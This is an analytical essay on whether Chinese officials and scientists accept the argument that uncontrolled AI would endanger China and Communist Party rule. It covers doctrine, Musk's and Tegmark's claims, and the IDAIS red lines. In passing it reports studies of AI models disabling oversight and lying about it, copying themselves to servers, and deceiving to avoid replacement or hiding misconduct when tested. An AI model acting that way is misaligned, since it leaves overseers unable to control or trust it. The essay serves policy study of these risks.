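# How Chinese officials and experts receive the warning that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself

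## Loss of control, political security and who speaks for China

Companies in China and the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, scientists, officials and company heads in both countries have argued over whether people could one day lose control of such systems. Some who fear this make the self-threat argument to governments. It holds that an uncontrolled AI system would first endanger the state that built it, no matter who wins the AI race. A government that builds such a system before anyone knows how to control it would therefore risk its own survival, which in China means the rule of the Communist Party.

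Some observers, many of them abroad, expect the Party to heed warnings about uncontrolled AI because its top priority is staying in power. Several of China's best-known computer scientists describe uncontrolled AI as a danger to all of humanity. Security officials worry more about enemies using AI against the Party, and others in government and industry think falling behind the United States is the greater danger. These groups often use the same few terms to mean different things.

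### What "loss of control" means

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies "loss of control" to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose systems, such as chatbots, can do many kinds of task. China has a nominee on the report's advisory panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. The panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy, but Chinese experts did help review the text.

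The word "anyone" is important to the argument that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself, because it covers the government, police and army of the country where the system runs as well as the company that trained it.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario, which an ordinary malfunction would not meet. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by hiding what it does, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use those abilities in harmful ways, because somebody directs it to or because its training gave it goals its makers did not intend. And people must have placed it somewhere it can do damage, with access to money, computing power or critical infrastructure.

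From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) still consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their own progress. But laboratory tests had found early signs of these abilities. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study, a model copied itself, or what researchers had presented to it as itself, to new servers. The length of task that agents could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The judgement predates every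 model released in 2026.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually say "safety" when they mean freedom from accidents and "security" when they mean protection from enemies. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), which translators can render either way. The State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era", 2025) has neighbouring headings on *renmin anquan*, the *anquan* of the people, and *zhengzhi anquan*, political *anquan*. In a rough English version that the American China scholar Erickson (2025) posted in *New White Paper*, these become "people's safety" and "political security".

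In December 2024 leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), or AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese political language, disagreed. He interprets the pledge in light of official standards on AI *anquan*, which ten of the signatories contributed to and which list political content as the first risk.

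The two meanings of "safety" are compatible, since a company can worry about both a runaway model and a chatbot's answer on Taiwan. Usage has also shifted. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), Chinese talk of AI safety before late 2022 was largely about controlling content, and only afterwards did a growing number of senior academics with government ties raise catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. The word alone therefore doesn't show which risk a speaker means, and a reader has to look at what the speaker proposes to test, forbid or prevent.

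### Political security comes first

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, set out the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Party commission on national security. The approach extends security far beyond armies and borders. The 2025 white paper lists AI among twenty fields of security, along with others such as food, finance and the deep sea.

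Political security ranks above the other fields of security. In Article 3 of the National Security Law, legislators told officials to "take the security of the people as purpose, take political security as the foundation", in the English of DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The word translated as "foundation" is *genben* (根本), or root, in the original text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015). Official English, as in China Daily (2025), calls political security "the fundamental task". The white paper has a heading on putting political security in first place, and defines its core as the security of the regime and of the system, above all the leadership and ruling status of the Communist Party.

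Official doctrine does not admit that the people's safety and the Party's rule could conflict. A Chinese Academy of Sciences study sheet cites Xi as saying that the people's security is the central aim, that political security is its fundamental guarantee, and that only the unity of the two with the national interest will bring, among other things, the Party's long-term rule. The white paper goes further and claims that China would fall apart without political security. It also tells officials to stop "non-political risks from spreading into political risks". An accident at an AI laboratory would start as a technical matter, but under this instruction officials must ask from the beginning whether it could threaten the Party's rule.

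That instruction is one reason the self-threat argument looks promising in Beijing, because listeners there already rank threats by their effect on Party rule. But the instruction could also lead them to focus on the threats to Party rule they know best, such as dissent and foreign infiltration.

### What officials mean by "controllable"

Chinese official texts often pair *anquan* with *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Applied to AI, the pair can refer to at least three separate aims.

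Loss of control means that an AI system escapes the people who run it. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, issued in September 2024 by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, includes the possibility that future AI will slip out of human control among the risks it covers.

Misuse control means preventing enemies and criminals from using the technology for their own ends. Article 25 of the National Security Law calls for the "security and controllability" of core network technologies, important infrastructure and data, and for action against online attacks, hacking and the theft of secrets. The law predates modern chatbots, but the same concern easily extends to AI that can find holes in software.

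Content control means preventing AI from saying or spreading what the Party forbids. Article 25 covers this too, as its list of online offences includes spreading "unlawful or harmful information". In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, released standards that apply this aim to AI. Developers must guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. According to Colville, sample questions that accompanied an earlier stage of this work test, among other things, whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

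A model can easily meet one of these aims and fail another. A model that obeyed its operators perfectly but answered frankly about Taiwan would be under its operators' control but break the rules on content. If a model recited every approved phrase while copying itself to outside servers, it would follow the content rules but escape its operators' control, and testers who asked only about forbidden topics would pass it.

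A related phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", concerns foreign dependence. Article 24 of the same law calls for faster development of "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies. The danger here is that a foreign supplier could cut China off, as Washington tried to do with advanced AI chips from October 2022. An official who praises controllable AI in this sense may want China to build its own more powerful systems sooner. That would not help operators control the systems and might well make it harder.

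### Whose words count

Chinese officials and scholars publish a great deal about AI, and some of their texts carry much more weight than others. No official list ranks them, so the order in the table is an inference from the basic Party rule that lower bodies must carry out what higher bodies approve.

| Source, highest first | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the Central Committee (about 200 senior Party officials) | What the Party has committed itself to for years ahead | What a brief phrase means in practice, and when anyone will act on it |
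| Readouts of the Politburo (the two dozen top leaders) | What the leaders want lower officials to treat as settled | What they argued about in private |
| Xi's speeches | The priorities of the man whose phrases become doctrine | What editors cut before publication |
| *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal | Which arguments the Party's theorists may print under its name | Whether Xi agrees, unless the article is his own |
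| Ministers' articles | How a ministry reads the line, and what it wants for itself | Whether rival ministries accept that reading |
| Regulators' rules | What companies must do | Which of several fears lies behind the rule |
| Standards bodies | Which risks the state's technical experts take seriously | Whether any leader shares the worry |
| State media | What propaganda officials want a given audience to hear | What those officials believe |
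| Scholars | Which arguments are in circulation and safe to publish | What the leadership thinks of them |

Xi's place in the table is debatable because Chinese law tends to follow Party doctrine, and the doctrine in this case came from him. In December 2014 Li Shishi, then head of the legislature's commission for drafting laws, told legislators that the draft National Security Law was a way to carry out the Party centre's instructions and the holistic approach (Li, 2015, *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*). The law passed in July 2015, less than fifteen months after Xi's speech on that approach. A phrase of his on AI may be the first sign of a binding rule, or it may come to nothing, and nobody can tell which from the speech in which he used it.

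Texts at the top of the table have more authority but less detail. The Central Committee committed the whole Party when it called for an AI safety oversight system in the reform programme of its Third Plenum in July 2024, but the call was a single clause that used the word *anquan* without defining it. Singer and Sheehan found that for months afterwards there were no clear signs of a government-linked institution for AI safety.

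Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese officials judge a ministry's influence partly by the order in which ministries sign a regulation. The CAC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI first, followed by the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and then five other bodies. The same rules show that a regulator's draft is not necessarily the leadership's settled position. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars published objections, the technology company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the July version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

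Standards bodies rank lower, but they do not work alone. TC260 issued a second version of its framework in 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC guided the drafting, and the national computer emergency response centre brought in research institutes and companies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) says the framework mainly pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. A regulator has at least seen the risks on that list, but their inclusion does not show that the Politburo has discussed them.

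The audience for a statement matters about as much as the speaker's rank. Ding Xuexiang, whom the newsletter AI Safety in China counts among the country's top seven leaders, urged cooperation on AI safety in January 2025, but he was speaking at Davos to a largely foreign audience. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* counts 173 white papers since 1991 and argues that the government writes them for readers at home and abroad. For the 2025 paper on national security, the government released a short English abstract instead of a full translation. The sentence about the security of the regime and the system appears in the Chinese text, but the abstract has only the milder wording about a fundamental task.

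Scholars' statements are not binding, but scholars are often the ones who spell out what they mean by losing control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay, offers evidence against some foreigners' suspicion that these warnings are meant for audiences abroad. Most of the statements its author collected are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. The author allows that some speakers may want to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially those who came to the subject late and have little to add. Even sincere warnings are evidence about the state only when officials act on them, as the CAC did with the scholars' objections in 2023.

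## The view that Beijing will listen because uncontrolled AI would end Party rule

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, says he told senior Chinese officials in person in 2023 that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself, and that they took the warning seriously. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has repeated Musk's story and developed the argument further. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 wrote an open letter, signed by Musk among others, asking laboratories to pause the development of advanced AI. Both men use the argument to answer people in the West who say their countries can't slow down because China won't.

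### What Musk says he told Chinese officials

Musk visited Beijing and Shanghai from 30 May to 1 June 2023. He posted nothing on Twitter while he was there, so MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructs the visit from Chinese government readouts and sightings on social media. He met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, on the first day and the ministers for commerce and technology on the second. Reuters reported another meeting, with Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, which neither Musk nor the government had made public. According to the foreign ministry, Musk argued to Qin against cutting the supply chains between China and the United States. The magazine's account of the visit does not mention AI.

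Musk first gave his own account on 5 June, in a livestream with presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. He said he had warned officials that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed in China would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government", and he thought they "took that concern to heart" (AFP, *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI*, 2023). On 12 July he told two members of Congress that no government wants "to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, 2023). He added that he thought the Chinese were concerned about this risk and were taking action on regulation.

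Elon Musk gave the most explicit version of this view in a public conversation with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in September 2023. In Rev's transcript, *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* (2023), Musk recalls telling Chinese leaders that a superintelligence "could be in charge of China instead of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He says he raised this because Western leaders he had talked to about AI risk kept telling him that regulation at home would only give China the advantage.

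These accounts agree in substance, and Musk gave the first of them four days after leaving China, which counts in his favour. But he is the only source for them, and he never names the officials he spoke to. The Chinese foreign ministry had no immediate comment when CNBC asked about the story in 2024. Musk also has a stake in good relations with Beijing. Tesla's Shanghai factory made over half of the cars the company sold worldwide in 2022, and he told the members of Congress that he had "some vested interest in China". Officials who wanted to keep his investment had reason to listen politely, and he could easily have mistaken their attentive silence for agreement.

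### Whether the warning led to the 2023 rules

In July Musk suggested that China was regulating AI partly because of the danger he had described. Tegmark went further in an interview for CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said Musk got "a very strong reaction" from the officials, some of whom had never thought about the danger, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

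The regulations he meant are the CAC's rules on generative AI, and the dates do not fit. DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), dates the draft 11 April 2023, seven weeks before Musk landed. Public comment closed on 10 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2023). According to the official Chinese text of the final rules, a CAC meeting approved them on 23 May, a week before the visit. Seven government bodies issued the rules on 10 July. The version on the regulator's website, Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), is dated 13 July, six weeks after Musk's meetings and one day after his conversation with the members of Congress. The closeness of those last two dates may have helped the story spread. Butts (2023), in *Elon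 Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, reported the two events together in the South China Morning Post.

In his earliest account, Musk said he had understood from the officials that China would start regulating AI. This does not support the idea that he prompted the rules. AFP took him to mean the draft already in circulation, which it described as almost certain to become law.

Musk could still have influenced the final wording. The official text states that six other bodies agreed to the rules but doesn't say when, so one of them may have asked for changes in June. But no evidence links any change to him, and the best-documented changes loosened the rules on points that scholars and companies had complained about. A government newly frightened of superintelligence would more likely have tightened them. The rules also don't cover the danger he described, because Article 2 exempts companies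 and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train the kind of system Musk warned about without being subject to the rules until it released the system.

Musk's story is therefore evidence, from one witness with a stake in the matter, that some senior officials have heard the argument, but not that they acted on it.

### Tegmark's case against racing China

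In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark argues against what he calls the "entente" strategy, which he attributes to Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals advanced chips. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its rivals decided competing was no longer worthwhile.

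Tegmark objects that whoever won the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not be able to control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. To make such a system safe, he thinks, engineers would have to either find a way to control something much smarter than themselves or give it goals that match humanity's interests and ensure that it keeps them as it improves itself. He thinks it highly unlikely that either method will be ready in time. Most of the work that companies call alignment, he argues, trains chatbots not to say bad things and does little about any goals they might have. A race would make this worse because both sides would cut corners on safety to get ahead.

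He therefore calls the contest a "suicide race". He expects it to ruin both countries once either succeeds, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least comes out ahead of its rival. Machines with goals of their own would overthrow the American government and, in his words, "all current human power centers", including the Party.

At Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2024, he applied this to China. "They like their power. Why would they let some Chinese AI company build AGI", he asked, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). He told CNBC that Beijing would have this incentive even if the United States did not exist, so Americans had no need to persuade it. He expected each government to impose safety standards on its own companies, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. The two governments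 would then start to worry that North Korea might build AGI, and would together press the rest of the world to stop until somebody had solved the control problem.

Tegmark also argues that Beijing would lose little by holding back AGI. He distinguishes AGI from "tool AI", which people can control and which does specific jobs, such as driving cars or helping to find new drugs. Companies could sell any tool that met national standards. AGI would have to meet numerical limits like those for jet engines, which he says must have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour of use, and nobody could show today that it would. This is important to the Party, which wants economic growth as well as power. If tools can deliver nearly all the growth, the Party gives up only the one system that could depose it. But if AGI would bring far more wealth or military strength than tools can, the Party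 would give up much more, and Tegmark gives little evidence on this beyond a list of what tools can already do.

### The premises

Neither man sets the argument out formally. In its strongest form, as applied to China, it has four premises:

1. The Party puts its own rule above every other goal.
2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and one that nobody controls would end the rule of any government.
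3. Such a system would therefore ruin the state that built it, whoever won the race.
4. The Party is able to stop its own companies from building one, and has reined in powerful companies before.

If all four are true, Beijing has reason to restrain its developers out of self-interest, even without a treaty or any goodwill towards Washington.

Few people dispute that the Party puts its own rule first, since its doctrine makes political security the foundation of national security. Its power over companies is also well documented. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recounts how regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, when it grew too powerful. They forced it to restructure, and Ma in effect went into hiding. The Diplomat connects the wider regulation of those years with a collapse in start-up funding. Venture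 funds in yuan raised $125 billion in 2017, their peak, and $5.38 billion in 2024. Regulation can't have caused the whole decline, because the peak came three years before what the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the government loosened its restrictions from 2022 to help the economy grow. So the Party can stop a company, but it relented when growth was at stake. A halt on AGI would have to last until somebody solved the control problem, which could take decades. Ant was also a private company. Its case is a fair answer to Tegmark's question of why Beijing would let "some Chinese AI company" build AGI, but it is weak evidence of whether the leaders would stop a project that the army or a ministry was running on their orders.

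The claim that uncontrolled AI would harm its builder, whoever wins the race, has some support, since the builder is likely to be the first to connect the system to anything important. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, replied that an uncontrolled system could end up in charge of the infrastructure that keeps the United States secure, including its nuclear and financial systems. He was writing about America, but a Chinese state that put AI into its police, banks and army would expose itself to the same risk.

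The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody could control a superintelligence. If the builder could control it, this would be an ordinary arms race, and the Party's attachment to power would become a reason to win. Whether that attachment leads to restraint or to racing therefore depends on whether the leaders believe they could control a superintelligence. Tegmark writes that American supporters of the entente strategy agree with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and differ only in predicting that they will keep control. Leaders in Beijing could easily make the same prediction about themselves.

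### Why the Party might hear the warning and race anyway

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a system of rules and technology that limits what AGI may do inside the country. She told CNBC that people had similarly predicted Beijing would limit the internet out of fear for Party rule, and that all of those predictions proved false.

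Tegmark's side can reply that internet censors had to manage only the people and companies using a network, and could threaten those people with prison, whereas they would have to manage a superintelligence itself, which by definition would plan better than they could. This seems right to me as a point about the technology, but it doesn't answer Schaefer, who was predicting what officials will do. The reply would persuade only people who already accept that superintelligence is different. China's leaders have heard for thirty years that some new technology would escape their control, and they have kept control each time, so they have reason to discount the next such warning.

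Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' select committee on China, raised a harsher objection with Musk during the July 2023 conversation. Even if Chinese leaders took the warning to heart, he said, it would not be enough to slow them down, and Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". That plan needs an AI system that obeys Xi, and the self-threat argument rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build an obedient superintelligence. But to pursue the plan, Xi would only have to believe that his engineers could build one, and it isn't obvious who in his system would gain by telling him they couldn't.

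Beijing may also fear an American superintelligence more than its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional body behind the Manhattan Project proposal, writes in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power. It says China under Xi has recognised the advantages of seizing the "high ground" and hopes this will underpin national rejuvenation. Chinese leaders who read American strategy papers will find the same reasoning used against China. The entente strategy openly aims to force the Party to accept terms, and it would work best if the Americans kept perfect control of their system.

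The effect on the argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose Chinese leaders believe that the Americans will build a superintelligence whatever China does, that the Americans have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that a superintelligence under firm American control would bring the Party down half the time. If China holds back, the Party falls to the runaway system in 20 per cent of cases and to the Americans in another 40 per cent, for a total of 60 per cent. If China races and wins, with the same 20 per cent risk of losing control, the Party falls in only 20 per cent of cases, so racing looks much better. Now suppose that a race makes both sides careless and raises the risk of losing control to 70 per cent. Then the Party falls in 70 per cent of cases even if China wins, and holding back, at 60 per cent, is safer.

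For the warning to make Beijing hold back, Chinese leaders must believe both that loss of control is possible, or even fairly likely, and that either racing makes it much more likely or Washington will hold back too. Tegmark claims that racing makes it more likely, but he is less consistent about Washington. He told CNBC that Beijing would have reason to refrain even without an American rival, yet in *The Hopium Wars* he writes that if the West pursues the entente strategy, this "virtually guarantees that China will too". These statements are consistent only if governments often act against their own interests because they wrongly hope to stay in control, which is what he means by "hopium". That is plausible, but it makes his argument about what Beijing ought to do a poor guide to what it will do.

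On the day Musk told the members of Congress that no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it, he launched his own AI company, xAI. He said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to grow an AI "in a good way". A Chinese official could accept Musk's warning and reason the same way.

### What Chinese authors can say in print

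If Chinese leaders did fear that AI might overthrow the Party, they might never say so publicly, and their scholars might not dare to write it. This is an inference from how censors treat related subjects, not from any rule or leaked instruction that names the argument. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 forbade AI-generated content on the subversion of state power, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the regulator is unlikely to welcome an essay on how AI might overthrow the Party. Censors have also restricted AI news for reasons of national pride. In 2017 they told websites not to livestream the match between AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, and the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, according to Herman's essay for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The episode shows that AI can be a sensitive subject in China, but not that this particular argument is one.

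The risk of human extinction from AI is clearly not a taboo subject in China. In July 2023 the state-run Global Times, on its English site, published a speech to the UN Security Council in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that AI could cause human extinction. Since human extinction would also end Party rule, a Chinese author who wanted to argue safely that AI threatens the Party could write about humanity and leave readers to draw the conclusion. An author who had never thought about the threat to the Party would write the same sentences, so silence on the point proves little either way. Accounts of private meetings would be better evidence, especially if more than one participant gave them, and so far Musk's is the main one.

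*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated in October), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements on AI by Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Ding, Chinese diplomats, TC260 and several leading scientists. Many of them concern loss of control, but none that it quotes connects loss of control with the end of Party rule. MIRI, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has more reason than most to find a Chinese author openly making that argument.

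The main premises of this argument appear separately in Chinese sources. Official doctrine puts the Party's rule first. Zeng said on a panel in Washington in spring 2026 that there was no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. He and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, shared the panel with Tegmark before an American audience, where the argument about Party rule would have been easy to raise. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, the two Chinese scholars helped make the case there that advanced AI poses risks no country can manage alone.

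## The scientists' view: a danger to all of humanity

Zeng and Xue are among the Chinese scientists and policy scholars who describe uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone on Earth. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces such worries among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s. In 2023, some of the country's most senior computer scientists began signing joint warnings with foreign colleagues, which helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in Beijing.

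### What the scientists fear

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

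A year later he gave a more technical reason to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, saying that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Yao made his name in the theory of computation, where researchers can prove that a method always works or that breaking a code would take an impossible amount of computing time, but nobody has a comparable proof of what a large AI model will do.

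Without proofs, developers have to rely on tests, and Yao has also endorsed the claim that models can cheat on them. In Shanghai in July 2025, he signed a statement on AI deception. The signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. He helped start the meetings that produced the Shanghai statement, and his views are clearest in the texts he signed there. Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control at all times. In 2024 he and Yao co-wrote, with others, an article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible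 loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision and self-driving vehicles, lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He reportedly warned about AI that improves itself in July of that year.

### Zeng Yi in the People's Daily

On 9 January 2026 the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, printed an interview with Zeng on page 7. Peng Fei, one of its commentators, asked him why scientists and public figures around the world had signed a call in October 2025 to pause the development of superintelligence.

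In the People's Daily interview, Zeng distinguishes AGI, which he calls an information-processing tool of roughly human ability, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive. He says researchers have found that leading language models facing replacement used deception to preserve themselves, and that models which realised they were being tested deliberately hid their misconduct. He asks what people should expect of superintelligence if today's systems do this.

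Peng objected that every technological revolution had brought disruption and that people had always learned to manage it. Zeng replied that superintelligence might think for itself, so it cannot fairly be compared with earlier tools. He said the core risk was alignment failure and loss of control (对齐失败和失控), because a system's great ability could amplify a small mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. He expects such mismatches because AI systems learn from the internet, which records a great deal of bad human behaviour.

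Zeng thinks the training method developers mostly use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will probably fail to solve this for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind of answers they prefer. He doesn't explain why it would fail, but the usual reason is that people can't reliably rate the work of something that understands far more than they do. He would rather have the system develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This is the weakest part of his case, because a machine that arrived at its own morality would be even harder to control, and Chinese officials want AI to be controllable. He also predicts that superintelligence would be conscious, but the warning doesn't depend on this, because a system could escape control without feeling anything.

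At the end of the interview, Peng complained that some developed countries had pressed the accelerator to the floor. Zeng warned against an arms race, called for an international body with power to act, and said that developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty. He said it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety. He did not call on any Chinese laboratory to stop or mention any danger to the Party.

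Five weeks later China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026). The editors left out the passage on deceptive models and the sentence naming alignment failure and loss of control as the core risk. They may only have been saving space, but if the warning had been meant to impress foreigners, it would hardly have been more alarming in Chinese than in English.

### Five meetings and what they asked for

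The scientists' most detailed demands come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in October 2023. The non-profit Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The signatories from Chinese institutions were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. IDAIS (2023) said governments, especially those of leading AI countries, had a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition", and proposed an international process for coordinating on advanced AI. It warned of a serious risk that future systems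 would escape human control altogether, and said users easily got round developers' safety filters.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red lines. Thirteen people from Chinese institutions signed the statement. They included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as well as Zhang Peng, head of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The table lists the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

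| Red line | What no AI system may do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or build a new system of similar or greater ability in that way | Self-improvement that people approve and assist |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | How much is undue |
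| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Attacks that people direct |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Occasional deception, and deception of ordinary users |

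The deception line protects the others, because a regulator can't enforce a limit if the system hides what it can do. The line on replication and improvement forbids an AI system to improve itself alone, but it allows recursive self-improvement under supervision. Researchers could let AI do most of the work of building each successor as long as they approved and helped with it, even if they understood less of the work each time.

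The Beijing signatories asked states to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They wanted countries to admit foreign AI products only if an international audit found that the exporting country's rules met global standards. Developers would have to show, through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

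Twelve people from Chinese institutions, including Xue, Zeng, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in Venice in September 2024. It says developers should demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, and states should set up an international body that could eventually verify how each country enforces this. It also calls for emergency preparedness agreements and more research on verification, so that one government could check another's claims without trusting it. A global public good benefits every country regardless of who pays for it, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others.

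The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists fifteen signatories from Chinese institutions. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu signed again, but Zeng's name is missing. New names included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The scientists asked governments to require thorough safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They also called for red lines that countries could verify and for AI designed to be safe from the start.

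By the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the emphasis had moved to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. The full text, published in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. The scientists expected people with minimal resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the wider risks.

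The scientists asked the United States and China in particular to build their own capacity to test advanced models. They also called on governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. They wanted developers to give vetted defenders early access, check the identity of users of the most dangerous models, and filter hazardous biological data out of the training of open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. This last request would particularly affect China, because many of the world's leading developers of open models are Chinese.

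### Why they speak of humanity

All five statements describe a danger to humanity, to society or to states in general. The Ditchley text comes closest to warning that uncontrolled AI would threaten China itself when it says that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Party is one such institution, but the sentence is about AI that does what its makers intended, so a reader in Beijing could just as easily apply it to a rival's AI under that rival's control as to AI that has escaped control.

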